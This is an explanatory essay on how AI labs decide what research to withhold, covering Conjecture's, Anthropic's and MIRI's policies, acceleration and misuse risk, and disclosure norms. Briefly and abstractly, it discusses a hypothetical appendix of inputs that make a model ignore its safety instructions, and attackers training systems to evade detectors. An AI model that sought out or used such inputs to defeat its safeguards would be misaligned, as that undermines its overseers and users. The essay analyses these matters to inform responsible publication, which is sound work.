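# Infohazard review policies at AI labs: what they are and how their quality can be judged from outside

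## What an infohazard review decides

In an infohazard review, an AI lab decides whether, when and in what form to share a piece of research outside the lab, or outside the team that produced it. The research may be a paper, blog post, code, dataset, evaluation result or a passage in a longer document. Publishing usually does good, because other researchers can check the work and build on it. Labs review research because a few outputs might do more harm than good, and publication can't be undone.

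In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He left out false information, which does harm in more familiar ways. AI labs have since come to use "infohazard" for the information itself, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it.

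*Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes two meanings of "infohazard". Some information harms whoever hears it. In one of Bostrom's lighter examples, his father planned to watch the repeat of a match, but Bostrom's grandfather could not help hinting at the result. Other information does not harm the hearer but becomes dangerous as it spreads or when it reaches the wrong people. Only this second kind concerns an AI lab. For example, reading about a faster way to train a neural network does not harm the reviewer.

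Bostrom also sorted hazards by what they convey to the reader. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea whose details a capable reader can work out alone, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. These differences matter to a reviewer because an editor can cut a sequence from a paper, but if the hazard is the paper's central idea, cutting it leaves little of the paper.

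### Acceleration and misuse

Two risks dominate these reviews. Acceleration risk is the risk that a publication speeds up the development of more capable AI by others. For example, Conjecture lists a programming technique that trains networks in less time among its presumptive infohazards. Such a technique counts as hazardous even if nobody means any harm, but only on the view that AI is already advancing faster than people can learn to make it safe. Conjecture holds that view, and so does Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it generally does not publish research that makes AI systems better across the board, because it does not want to speed up progress. A reader who welcomes faster progress will regard withholding that research as a loss.

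Misuse risk is the risk that a publication helps someone do deliberate harm, for example with a weapon or a cyberattack. A milder case is a method for making realistic fake video, which a film studio would use for effects and a swindler for impersonation. The reviewer has to consider who would want to abuse the method and whether they have the skill and the computers to do it. Acceleration can happen without anyone intending harm, and the readers who matter most are competent engineers doing their ordinary jobs at other laboratories.

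Labs that say they review their research do not all screen for the same risks. Conjecture's rules cover only acceleration. Google stated in 2019 that it reviews research for "potential risks for abuse" before sharing it. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) singled out Google's position as one of the most notable public ones at the time.

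### Why safety research needs review too

Safety research can also advance capabilities, so a lab can't rely on a rule of publishing the first and keeping the second private. Anthropic's way of sorting its projects comes close to that rule. Besides capabilities research, which it mostly keeps private, it names "alignment capabilities", which are new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science", which studies whether those ways work. Its own example of the overlap is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic counts the technique as safety research but grants that it also generates economic value, and people in the field still argue about whether it belongs under safety.

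A commenter on Anthropic's essay suggested that more interpretability research, the study of the computations inside a trained network, should perhaps stay private, though Anthropic files it under alignment science. The commenter's example was Hyena, a replacement for attention that Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Hyena Hierarchy*. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. It compares every pair of positions in a text, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Hyena uses long filters and multiplication instead, and the computation it needs grows only slightly faster than the length. Poli and colleagues reported that Hyena matched the quality of a standard model with 20% less training compute on texts of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments), and that the Hyena operator ran 100 times faster than optimised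 attention at 64,000 tokens.

Poli and colleagues used interpretability research when designing their architecture. Earlier researchers had studied how attention recalls an item it has seen before and continues a repeated pattern. Poli and colleagues turned such abilities into small test tasks, found where rival designs did worse than attention, and adjusted their own design until it did as well. The tests took minutes to run, and performance on them tracked performance on real text to some degree. In the post announcing the work, they wrote that it would not have been possible without several earlier lines of research, including "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers", the standard architecture for language models.

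That is good evidence that safety research can feed capabilities research, but weak evidence about how much. Poli and colleagues tested language models with under one billion parameters, and we can't tell from generous credit in an announcement how much later Hyena would have come without the interpretability papers. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online post, describes the same kind of borrowing in H3, a design from December 2022. This second known case adds little, because Hyena is a direct generalisation of H3 and the two belong to a single line of work.

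Safety research can also be misused. Bostrom observed that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. For example, a list of inputs that defeat a model's safeguards helps both the engineers who must fix the safeguards and anyone who wants to get past them.

### One paper's way through a review

Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings AI companies together with other groups, describes reviews ranging from a simple checklist for the individual researcher to an approval process with several stages and many participants. To illustrate the fuller process, suppose that an interpretability team writes a paper whose main finding is the mechanism a language model uses to retrieve a fact from an early part of a long document. One section reports that a different ordering of the training data makes the mechanism form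 sooner and cuts training time by a tenth. An appendix lists forty inputs that switch the mechanism off, so that the model loses track of its instructions, including those about safety.

The lead author first fills in a form that asks whether the work could speed up training or help someone attack a system. For most papers, the honest answer to both questions is no, and they are released without further review. Partnership on AI recommends quick approval of this kind because researchers will find ways around a review that delays every paper. The weakness is that it relies on the author's judgement. Authors want to publish and, as Partnership on AI points out, have rarely had training in risk assessment. If an author thinks of the paper as pure safety work and answers no to both questions, nobody reviews it further.

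If the author answers yes, someone outside the project gives the paper a first reading. Partnership on AI drafted questions for this purpose, and several apply here. The reader considers how likely another group is to make the discovery anyway, and how soon. The reader also considers who might want to use the work maliciously and whether they have the resources. Two other questions involve imagining regret a year later, first for having published and then for having held back. The reader also has to assess each part of the paper separately. The main finding would help safety teams elsewhere and seems to threaten nobody, but the training section carries acceleration risk and the appendix carries misuse risk.

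Those two parts are hard enough that the reader passes them to a senior person or a committee. A laboratory may also consult outsiders. Partnership on AI suggested a pool of experts bound by confidentiality agreements, including security specialists, social scientists and science-fiction writers. The choice of people matters because a committee of research managers and one of security engineers will probably see different dangers in a list of forty inputs.

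Then comes the decision, and publishing or withholding are only its two extremes. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the options by content, timing and distribution: what a laboratory releases, when, and to whom. For the invented paper they come to this:

| Outcome | What the laboratory does | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Releases the whole paper | The paper, but no sign that a review took place |
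| Edit | Cuts the training section and describes the forty inputs without listing them | A shorter paper, with no gap unless the laboratory marks one |
| Delay | Waits until engineers have repaired the weakness | A paper that came late for no visible reason |
| Share privately | Sends the full text to safety teams at two other laboratories | Nothing, unless a recipient mentions it |
| Withhold | Keeps the paper inside | Nothing |

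A committee can combine these options. It might cut the training section permanently, hold the appendix for three months and publish the rest at once. Partnership on AI describes several kinds of delay. A laboratory can announce a release date in advance, release the work in stages and watch how people use it, or wait for an event such as a rival group coming close to the same result.

All of the intermediate outcomes have risks and drawbacks. Partnership on AI describes them as ways to make abuse harder and delay it, with no guarantee of permanent protection. It also describes a scenario in which an organisation publishes the parts it wrongly judges harmless and a student reconstructs the rest. A paper with its key parts missing is also harder for other scientists to reproduce, and a laboratory that shares privately must decide whom to trust.

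### What else can keep a paper unpublished

A laboratory may withhold research for reasons unrelated to infohazards. An infohazard review differs from these in whose harm it considers, which is harm to the world outside the laboratory. Trade-secret protection guards the laboratory's own lead. Bostrom lists the risk of losing that lead separately as the intellectual property hazard, in which one firm's knowledge reaches another and weakens the first firm's position. Reputation management guards the laboratory against embarrassment. Conjecture's policy expressly excludes public-relations and reputational hazards.

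University review boards carry out ethics reviews to protect the people whom researchers study, generally before a project begins. An infohazard review generally comes later, when there is something to publish. Whittlestone and Ovadya would like AI researchers to assess risk earlier too, but they concede that this is difficult because so much AI research produces general abilities with no fixed use.

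The decision to launch a model is also separate from the decision to publish research, because a company can offer a product to millions of people without explaining how it works. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. Its reasons for waiting resembled the ones it gives for not publishing. The two decisions overlap when the research output is itself a model, as with GPT-2, which OpenAI at first declined to release in full in 2019.

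Withholding material from one paper can serve several of these purposes at once. If the laboratory in the example cuts the training section, it slows other developers and keeps a cost advantage over them. If it also drops the appendix, it denies attackers a list of working inputs and avoids a news story about a model that stops following its safety instructions. The managers may not know which motive mattered most. For acceleration risk, the motives overlap almost completely, since competitors would like to have any result that would speed up other laboratories.

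Outside observers recognized early that laboratories could abuse infohazard review. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted institutions that would stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. Partnership on AI lists, as one possible failure, a company whose restrictive release policy protects intellectual property under the guise of social responsibility. There are also incentives to publish, since researchers need publications for their careers and a company can gain influence by giving its tools away. A decision made out of self-interest can still be right. The training section might deserve to stay private even if the laboratory was thinking only of its competitors. Decisions in which the motives conflict are more informative. For example, a laboratory might withhold a result because of what an attacker could do with it, even though publishing would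 bring prestige and wouldn't help competitors.

### Policy, application and results

An outsider could judge a laboratory's written policy, its application or its results. The written policy sets out what staff must submit, who decides and on what grounds. Application is what staff do with actual papers. Results are the effects on the world of what the laboratory published and what it withheld.

Doing well on one of these guarantees little about the others. The laboratory in the example might have an excellent policy but an author who never ticked the box. It might have no written policy but a careful research director who caught the appendix anyway. Its committee might follow every step and still conclude, in good faith but wrongly, that the forty inputs were harmless. Or the laboratory might publish carelessly and cause no harm because no attacker read the appendix.

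The policy, its application and its results also call for different evidence. Anyone can read a policy if the laboratory publishes it. To judge how it is applied, an outsider needs records of particular decisions, or the word of people who were present. Outsiders can see results mainly when a laboratory under-withholds, which means publishing something it should have held back. Other people may then use the work, and sometimes they name it, as Hyena's designers did. Over-withholding, which means holding back something whose publication would have done more good than harm, is harder to see because outsiders can't cite a paper that never appeared or name the safety team that would have used it.

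## What the written policies say

A written policy is the easiest evidence for an outsider to check, but few AI labs have published one. The main exception is Conjecture, which posted its internal policy on 29 July 2022, word for word except for the details of its information security. Conjecture wanted outsiders to be able to hold it to its rules and expected organisations with similar rules could talk to each other more freely. It also asked for criticism.

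### What Conjecture counts as an infohazard

The policy applies to employees, interns and collaborators. It covers only information that could speed up work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The training section of the invented paper described earlier clearly falls under the policy. Because the policy leaves out misuse, it does not cover the appendix of forty inputs unless someone can argue that the appendix also helps people build stronger models.

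Conjecture gives five examples of "presumptive infohazards". Three are obvious: code that trains networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a new theory that leads to such techniques. The other two concern published techniques for faster training. Staff must not let outsiders learn that Conjecture has used one, or even that it is interested in using one. Conjecture's reason is that such news draws attention to the technique, a risk that Bostrom called an attention hazard. A rival that had ignored a paper may go back to it after hearing that another lab uses the method.

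Beyond these examples, the policy gives staff little help in deciding what is hazardous. It has no scale of severity and no probability above which a result counts as hazardous. The closest thing to a test is a pair of scenarios that Conjecture provides as advice alongside the policy. In both, a researcher on a public project thinks of new experiments. If the experiments might improve capabilities, Conjecture suggests talking privately with the project lead or the infohazard coordinator, who can start a secret project to find out how hazardous the idea is. If the chance of that is very small and the idea would help alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), the researcher can discuss it without treating it as secret. Conjecture doesn't define "very small", and tells anyone in doubt to follow the first scenario. It recognised the gap and promised to write better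 guidelines for assigning projects to levels after using the policy for some months.

### Secret, private and public

Conjecture gives every project one of three levels: secret, private or public. Staff can share information about a secret project only with people on a written list. They can share information about a private project with particular groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and at one other lab, and about a public project with anyone. Conjecture advises staff to use the private level sparingly because the boundaries of a group are vague. Each secret or private project has an access document, which lists who knows about it and which details they may share more widely.

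The levels apply to whole projects and code repositories wherever possible, because people find it easier to keep track of one secret than a hundred. Conjecture accepts that this makes more things secret than necessary. In the invented paper, the main finding seems harmless, but it would be secret because it came from the same project as the training section. If everyone who knows the secret agreed in writing, the team could add the finding to the list of shareable details, but that would only make it private.

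Secrecy also applies inside the company, which Conjecture justifies with a short calculation. If each of *n* people keeps every secret with probability *p*, and their slips are independent, the chance that all of them do is *p* to the power *n*. For thirty people, that is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% at 95% and 4% at 90%. At 95% reliability, cutting the group to five people raises the chance from 21% to 77%.

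The exact figures mean little, since nobody has measured how reliable the staff are, and colleagues who share habits won't make mistakes independently. The calculation is still a good argument for small groups, but it leaves out what the other twenty-five people would have done with the information. Conjecture acknowledges this loss elsewhere in the same post, saying that nearly all research ideas are valuable only because people share them.

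### Who has to agree

An infohazard coordinator has access to every secret and private project. The post gives this job to Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, and names three colleagues who would succeed him in turn. A second version of the text, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), lists the order of succession by position instead, from the chief executive down to the research leads.

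When a project begins, the coordinator and the project lead discuss what it covers, what already exists in writing, who knows about it and who should, and then propose a level. They do this before there are any results, so the process doesn't rely on an author ticking a box after finishing the paper. Anyone can ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator must agree unless he can show that the matter is too complicated to accept immediately. A project that could "conceivably lead to capabilities progress" should be secret by default.

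Making a project less secret takes much more agreement. Every member of the project and the coordinator must agree to move it from secret to private. To make it public, every member must agree, and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company must approve. In the original post, Conjecture listed four researchers it was considering for this outside role, including Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and said it was still approaching people. The second version still requires outside approval but doesn't name any candidates. An outsider can't tell from either version who took on the role, or whether anyone did.

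Conjecture allows a project to be made more secret but discourages it, warning that an attempt to hide something already public can attract more attention to it (the Streisand effect). Whoever proposes the change has to make the case to the project lead or the coordinator.

These rules give the coordinator a lot of power. If the members of a secret project disagree about letting someone else in, he decides. If they all agree, he can still refuse, though he is supposed to do so only when he knows something about the person that they don't. He also decides whether a leak was deliberate, and anyone who leaks deliberately is to be dismissed, including senior leaders. If he is the suspect, the next person in the succession judges the case, and Conjecture says it may bring in outsiders. One colleague's refusal is enough to stop a researcher from publishing, and the policy provides no way to appeal.

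### What staff admit and what they write down

Conjecture's staff don't have to volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if someone asks directly, they should admit that they follow an infohazard policy that hides things, and explain why. Conjecture calls this "meta-honesty". The rule is useful to outsiders because a direct question should get a truthful answer about whether the policy is in use. The answer won't reveal how much Conjecture is withholding. Conjecture would prefer that nobody without a need to know learns even how many secret projects exist.

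The advice to staff alongside the policy seems to conflict with this duty. According to the advice, a flat refusal to talk is sometimes best, but it is usually "easier and safer to avoid implying the existence of infohazards" by talking about other work. The two are compatible if the duty applies only to direct questions. A researcher asked at a conference what they are working on might then describe a public project without revealing that a secret one exists, but should say yes if asked whether Conjecture hides results.

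The policy would also leave a later reviewer with few useful records. The access documents would show who knew about a project, but nothing obliges the coordinator to write down why a project is secret, and staff are supposed to share information about secret and private projects by word of mouth where possible. A reviewer who arrived two years later would depend on people's memories for the reasons behind a decision. Keeping less in writing makes sense as a way to prevent leaks, since written material spreads and people forget that it exists. Conjecture warns, for example, that an online document can keep a deleted passage in its editing history.

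Conjecture's policy also sets no end date for secrecy. The company discusses the policy every quarter, when project leads check that their access documents are up to date, but the leads don't have to consider whether a project still needs to be secret. Conjecture recognises that keeping secrets for a long time is a strain. Many of its employees socialised mostly with colleagues, and it expected stressed or isolated people to be more likely to let something slip. Its possible remedies include not assigning anyone only to secret projects, but it doesn't promise to use them.

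### What the commenters objected to

Most of the criticism on the forum where Conjecture posted the policy was about delay. The longest comments came from someone at Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, who found the document thoughtful but opposed any rule that requires everyone to agree, at least in an organisation that needs to move fast. The commenter argued that either one person should own the decision or some fixed number of people should be able to block it.

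The commenter expected the outside advisers to be even slower, so a decision that should take days would take months. Lightcone's working assumption is that every outside party will be too slow. The proposed remedy was to sign the advisers up in advance as voters who promise to answer within a set time, such as a month.

The coordinator could hold things up as well. The commenter imagined a project that finishes two months late because the team couldn't get a quick answer about whom they could talk to, and so brought in three helpful colleagues long after they were needed. To prevent this, the coordinator could commit to deadlines:

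| Request | Suggested time for an answer |
|---|---|
| Sharing a private project with a particular person | The same day, ideally within three hours |
| Adding a collaborator to a secret project | Two days |
| Changing a project's level | Five working days for the coordinator's view, then a refusal or a plan within two weeks of the request |

The same commenter worried that a chief executive who alone knows every secret would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, and suggested that two people should know everything. The commenter ended by telling Conjecture not to take the comments too strongly, because the commenter thinks secrecy has serious drawbacks and doesn't know what to do about them.

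Another reader noticed that the more people at Conjecture know a secret, the harder it is to relax the secrecy, because all of them must agree. By Conjecture's own formula, if thirty people know a secret and each has a 95% chance of agreeing to relax it, the chance that all thirty agree is 21%. The true figure would probably be higher, because people talk to each other and often reach the same view. But the effect is real, and it doesn't depend on how dangerous the information is. The reader wanted a rule under which the difficulty grows more slowly than the group.

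To prevent leaks, one person suggested that staff memorise statements about sensitive work after colleagues had checked them for anything they might give away. Staff would then not have to improvise, though the collection of statements would itself be sensitive. Someone else asked for a progress report after six months, and noted the irony that Conjecture might be unable to give one without revealing something.

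No reply from Conjecture to these objections had been found by 7 October 2026. The second version of the policy keeps both rules that the Lightcone commenter disliked, but it is also dated July 2022, so it can't show whether Conjecture considered the criticism and rejected it. The commenters predicted from the text where delays would arise, and none of them had seen the policy in use.

### Anthropic's statement

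Anthropic's public account of its review is much shorter. It is a 2023 forum comment by Christopher Olah, an interpretability researcher at the company. He was replying to the reader who had raised the case of Hyena and asked how Anthropic decides what to publish.

Olah answered that Anthropic does not consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". It considers releases case by case, weighing the expected safety benefit against the risk of advancing capabilities. For difficult cases it has "a formal infohazard review procedure". He declined to discuss in detail what Anthropic regards as safe to publish, because he didn't think that would be responsible.

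This fills a gap in *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic's essay of the same month, which might leave the impression that Anthropic clears everything for release except capabilities research. Anthropic also wrote there that it tries to be thoughtful about demonstrating its most advanced capabilities, even when it publishes nothing about how they work.

Olah did not explain who carries out the formal review, what makes a case difficult enough to need one, or whether a researcher can challenge the result. He also did not say how much safety benefit would outweigh a given amount of acceleration. That depends on what the reviewers believe about AI. A reviewer who thinks current safety methods will mostly work might see little harm in a slightly faster pace, while one who thinks they will fail might want to hold back nearly anything that saves time. In the same discussion, Olah wrote that views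 among Anthropic's staff on how hard the problem is range from very pessimistic to optimistic. Different reviewers could therefore follow the procedure he described and reach different verdicts on the same paper.

Because the comment is from 2023, Anthropic may have changed the procedure since.

### Can a lab publish its criteria?

Olah's reason for saying so little is worth taking seriously, because a detailed list of what a lab withholds could show others where to look. Something similar happened in 1979, when the US Department of Energy tried to stop a magazine from printing activist Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Some of the supposedly secret data had already appeared in a students' encyclopedia. The department normally refused to comment on secrets that had got out, so people took its attempt at censorship as a sign that Morland was at least partly right.

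A participant told this story in the discussion under *Needed*, a 2020 post in which Vanessa Kosoy called on alignment researchers to agree on an infohazard policy. Kosoy thought AI-risk organisations might already have internal policies, but she knew of none that had shared or discussed theirs. She wanted a policy to settle how to decide whether to publish a result, whom to ask for advice, and what to do with a dangerous result. For example, researchers might share it within a small circle or continue the experiments in secret.

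The discussion produced two attempts at criteria, which differ in how much they would reveal. One grades a result on three scales. The first is how much progress it makes towards something still missing from very powerful AI, from clearly insufficient to plausibly a full solution. The second is how practical it is, from an abstract idea to a usable method. The third is how surprising it is, from a synthesis of known ideas to something completely unexpected. The training section of the invented paper would score low on progress and surprise but high on practicality, since any engineer could reorder the training data.

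The participant who proposed these scales recognized that anyone applying the first one needs a list of what is still missing, and that such a list might itself be an infohazard because readers would learn from it what to work on. Keeping the list secret would avoid that but make the criteria much harder to debate and pass on.

The other attempt was a rule that needs no such list. It uses a simple model in which alignment and capabilities are each measured by a single number, and the world is safe if alignment reaches its threshold before capabilities reach theirs. Nobody knows where the thresholds are, and any one paper makes only a small difference. Suppose a paper adds *a* to alignment and *c* to capabilities, while all future research will add *A* and *C*. The rule is to publish only if *a/c* exceeds *A/C*, so that the paper improves the balance.

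A reply showed that the rule can give the wrong answer for a group that publishes often. Suppose a group's papers usually have a far better ratio than the rest of the world's research, but one year it produces a result that is barely better. The result passes the rule, but the group would do better to withhold it, because its stronger papers have already raised the balance that the new result needs to improve. The rule can account for this by counting the group's own research in *A* and *C*, but then each decision depends partly on the group's other decisions.

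Nobody can measure these quantities, so the rule wouldn't settle a difficult case. But a lab could publish the rule without pointing anyone to a dangerous technique. It could also safely publish the facts missing from Olah's comment, such as who the reviewers are and how long a decision lasts. His argument is much stronger for detailed criteria than for most of the procedure. A lab could also publish its policy with the sensitive passages removed, as Zach Stein-Perlman has requested.

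Some participants doubted that detailed criteria would be worth much, because writing them requires foreseeing every important kind of result, and new insights are by definition unforeseen. One participant therefore preferred to judge each result on its details after talking with a few senior colleagues, so that the decision doesn't rest with the least cautious individual. This is close to Anthropic's case-by-case approach, which may well produce better decisions than a fixed rule but leaves outsiders with nothing to compare those decisions with.

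### The other labs

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, made non-disclosure its default. Most results would stay inside unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. This reversed the default at most institutions, where a possible infohazard gets published unless the researcher acts to stop it. MIRI's default protects against a careless author publishing something harmful, but a harmless and useful result can also stay private just because nobody asked for its release.

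No published infohazard policy from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI had turned up by 7 October 2026. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever did explain early on why it might publish less in future. He worried about a hard takeoff, in which AI improves itself very suddenly. If safe AI was also harder to build than unsafe AI, then sharing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He thought it would make sense to become less open as that point approached, but until then he favoured sharing everything because it helped with recruitment. His remarks give a general direction and the motives behind it, but they don't describe a procedure or show how OpenAI reviews papers today.

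Google's 2019 statement about reviewing research also gives no procedure. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, had an internal Institutional Review Committee that oversaw its human rights policy. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reported that this committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. This is evidence that the committee took part in at least one important release, but it doesn't establish that the committee sees ordinary research papers or screens for acceleration risk.

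Schuett and colleagues cited Conjecture's policy and said they expected most AI companies to have similar ones without making them public. They gave no evidence for this. Kosoy had made a similar but more tentative guess three years earlier. Anthropic has a formal procedure and has described it only in outline, which fits the expectation, but one example isn't enough to generalize to most companies. If a lab publishes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it has an unpublished policy or none.

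Schuett and colleagues also suggested that a company's ethics board could write the infohazard policy, review particular publications itself or commission an outside review. They thought the value of this would depend on whether the board has the right expertise and enough resources, and whether its decisions bind the company. None of the labs has said publicly whether its infohazard reviewers meet these conditions. Others have since proposed model procedures that cover all three.

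### The policies side by side

In the table below, "none found" means no public text on the point had been found by 7 October 2026. A lab may still have a rule that it keeps private or publishes under another name. "Not stated" means the lab has described its review but left the point out.

| Lab | Scope | Trigger | Who decides | Criteria | Appeal | Duration | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
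| Conjecture (2022) | AGI capabilities only | Start of a project, or a request to change its level | Coordinator and project lead at the start; all members and outside advisers before publication | Five examples and some scenarios | None against a refusal to publish | No end date | Access document for each secret or private project |
| Anthropic (2023) | All research releases | Each release; formal review for difficult cases | Not stated | Safety benefit against acceleration risk | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
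| MIRI (2018) | Most research results | Not needed, since results stay private by default | None found | Usually a specific safety benefit | None found | Until MIRI decides to release | None found |
| Google DeepMind | Abuse of research (Google, 2019) | Before sharing | A committee took part in the AlphaFold release | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| OpenAI, Meta and xAI | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

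Conjecture has published a detailed procedure but hardly any criteria. An employee or a visiting auditor could check whether Conjecture follows the procedure, for example by asking whether a secret project has an access document or whether outside advisers approved a publication, but this wouldn't show whether Conjecture had kept the right things secret. Anthropic has published a criterion, that reviewers should weigh the benefits of publishing against the risks, with hardly any procedure. The criterion addresses the more important question of what to keep secret, but almost any decision is compatible with it, because reviewers can say they weighed the benefits against the risks whether they publish a paper or withhold it.

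None of the published texts sets a date for reviewing a decision to withhold work or gives authors a right to appeal it. These gaps matter most for over-withholding. A technique for faster training is worth hiding only until other labs discover it, which may take a few months. After that, secrecy no longer slows anyone down, but it still keeps the work from safety researchers who could use it. A fixed review date would catch such cases. So would a right of appeal, because the authors are likely to be the first to notice that a rival has published the same thing.

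## When withholding helps, and why outsiders cannot see whether it was done well

Even a complete written policy would not show whether a lab keeps the right things secret, because that depends on what people outside the lab would have done with the research. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined when a publication helps attackers, who want to misuse a technology, more than defenders, who are trying to prevent the misuse.

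Their model covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth. Publishing a paper that would help attackers more than defenders might therefore still do more good than harm overall.

### What attackers and defenders gain

A publication gives attackers little if they would have gained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from another attacker. How likely that is depends on who has the skill and equipment to make the discovery. Publication matters a great deal if only a few research groups could make the discovery and none of them would misuse it, but it may hardly matter if the attackers include world-class experts.

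Researchers often argue for publishing on the grounds that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe want reviewers to ignore that argument and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose ten labs find the same hazardous method in the same year. If each publishes because it expects the others to, the method comes out at once, though all ten together might have kept it private for years. But one lab can't decide for the other nine, and if one of them is certain to publish, a lab that holds back gives up the credit and protects nobody. Partnership on AI's questions for a first reading include how likely another group is to make the discovery, which is close to the argument Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude. Two careful reviewers could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same paper, depending on whose guidance they follow.

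To benefit from a paper, attackers must also find it, understand it and turn it into something that works. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a large investment and further knowledge. Defensive research can also help attackers, because the design of a system that detects attacks shows them what to avoid.

The people who gain most from a publication are moderately capable, because those with little skill can't apply it and those with the most skill could have made the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls in it depends on what the lab releases. An original insight helps skilled groups that would not quite have reached it alone. Code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper's description, and a trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one. A reviewer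 can stop many potential attackers by releasing a paper without the code or the model, although others may later use the paper to write easier tools.

A warning likewise helps defenders little if the misuse is obvious, but a lot if the paper reveals one of a system's many hidden weaknesses. The benefit also depends on how many people will work on a fix, whether one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. A website's owner can repair it for all its users at once, but if a type of lock turns out to be weak, every owner of a building that uses it has to replace the locks.

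Where no fix exists, knowledge can help attackers almost exclusively. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of 1960s research on uranium enrichment. Publishing it would have helped countries such as India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but hardly helped them protect their own, because centrifuge designs are no use for building bunkers.

### A cloned voice

AI research provides less extreme cases. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss one in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. Suppose a lab finds a way to clone a voice from a much shorter recording, and no such tool is on sale. It has to decide whether to release the paper, the code and the trained model.

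Few of the fraudsters do research on speech, so they are unlikely to invent the method themselves. They probably couldn't build a working system from the paper alone. With the trained model, they would need only a short recording of the victim's boss, so releasing the model would help them far more than releasing the paper.

Some defenders would gain too. A bank's security team could use the model to train a detector, or to show staff how convincing a fake can be. But a large technology company with its own AI researchers might well have found the method on its own, so publication would help it less. Shevlane and Dafoe make this point about Facebook, which they expected to be among the most likely to discover such things independently.

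The main difficulty is fixing the weakness. The fraud works because people recognise each other by voice, and no update can stop them from doing that. A detector might have to monitor ordinary calls, which would take a lot of computation and sometimes flag real people as fakes. Attackers can also train a cloning system against the detector until the detector fails. A related problem arose with Grover, a 2019 model that writes fake news articles. When a detector was used to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector then trained on many of them. A company could instead tell its staff to call back on a known number before paying anyone. That would stop many of these frauds, but each company would have to adopt the rule and each employee would have to follow it.

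On these assumptions, the lab should publish a warning, and perhaps the paper, but keep the model back. The answer would change once anyone could buy a tool of the same quality, because attackers would have the ability anyway. It would also change if the lab developed a cheap and reliable detector. The lab might then hold the model for a few months while telephone companies installed the detector. Whittlestone and Ovadya gave this use of delay as a reason restricting release might help even if another group would eventually develop the same technology. An outsider who learned only that the lab had withheld a voice model couldn't tell which of these assumptions its reviewers had made.

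### How far the comparison with software flaws holds

Many AI researchers took their arguments about publication from computer security, where people who find a software flaw commonly warn its maker before publishing. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, used this comparison in 2019 to justify releasing his team's language model in full, arguing that researchers need access to such tools to expose and guard against malicious uses. Aaron Gokaslan, who had reproduced GPT-2 as a student at Brown University, noted that the delay for software flaws is often only about a month, and criticised OpenAI for waiting several.

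Publishing a software flaw often does improve security, and Shevlane and Dafoe's model explains why. Such flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers may well discover them anyway. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the weakness completely, and many programs install it automatically. A short delay is therefore enough to give defenders the advantage. No comparable repair exists for an AI model that imitates people, so the custom of a one-month delay is a poor guide to how long a lab should withhold one.

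The custom can fail even in security. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He acknowledged that the only simple remedy that would fully solve the problem was to give up master keys. Locksmiths, who were more secretive about such weaknesses, accused him of irresponsibility. He had followed the norms of a field where repairs are cheap, but this repair meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

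The comparison with software flaws works better for attacks on an AI system itself, such as the forty inputs in the invented paper. Attackers who experiment with the model might find some of these inputs themselves. If the lab runs the model on its own computers, its engineers can retrain it or filter the inputs once and protect every user. But the lab can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The weakness may also come from something basic about how the model processes text, in which case blocking forty inputs would leave many others that work.

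Publication norms also differ between the two fields. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) reported 332 papers on attacks and 297 on defences at AI venues, and found that security venues lean more heavily towards attacks. Four leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, AAAI, ICLR and ICML) each had more papers on defences than on attacks, while computer vision remained strongly focused on attacks. A lab that publishes many attacks may therefore be following the habits of its field, so outsiders can't infer from a count of its papers that its review is lax. The counts also don't show whether any of the defences work.

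Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant share of cases, and does so more often than publishing software flaws. They argued from general features of the field rather than measuring the harm from any set of papers, and they expected large differences between kinds of AI research. Their conclusion is a good reason to review papers that carry misuse risk, but it doesn't show how many of those papers a lab should withhold.

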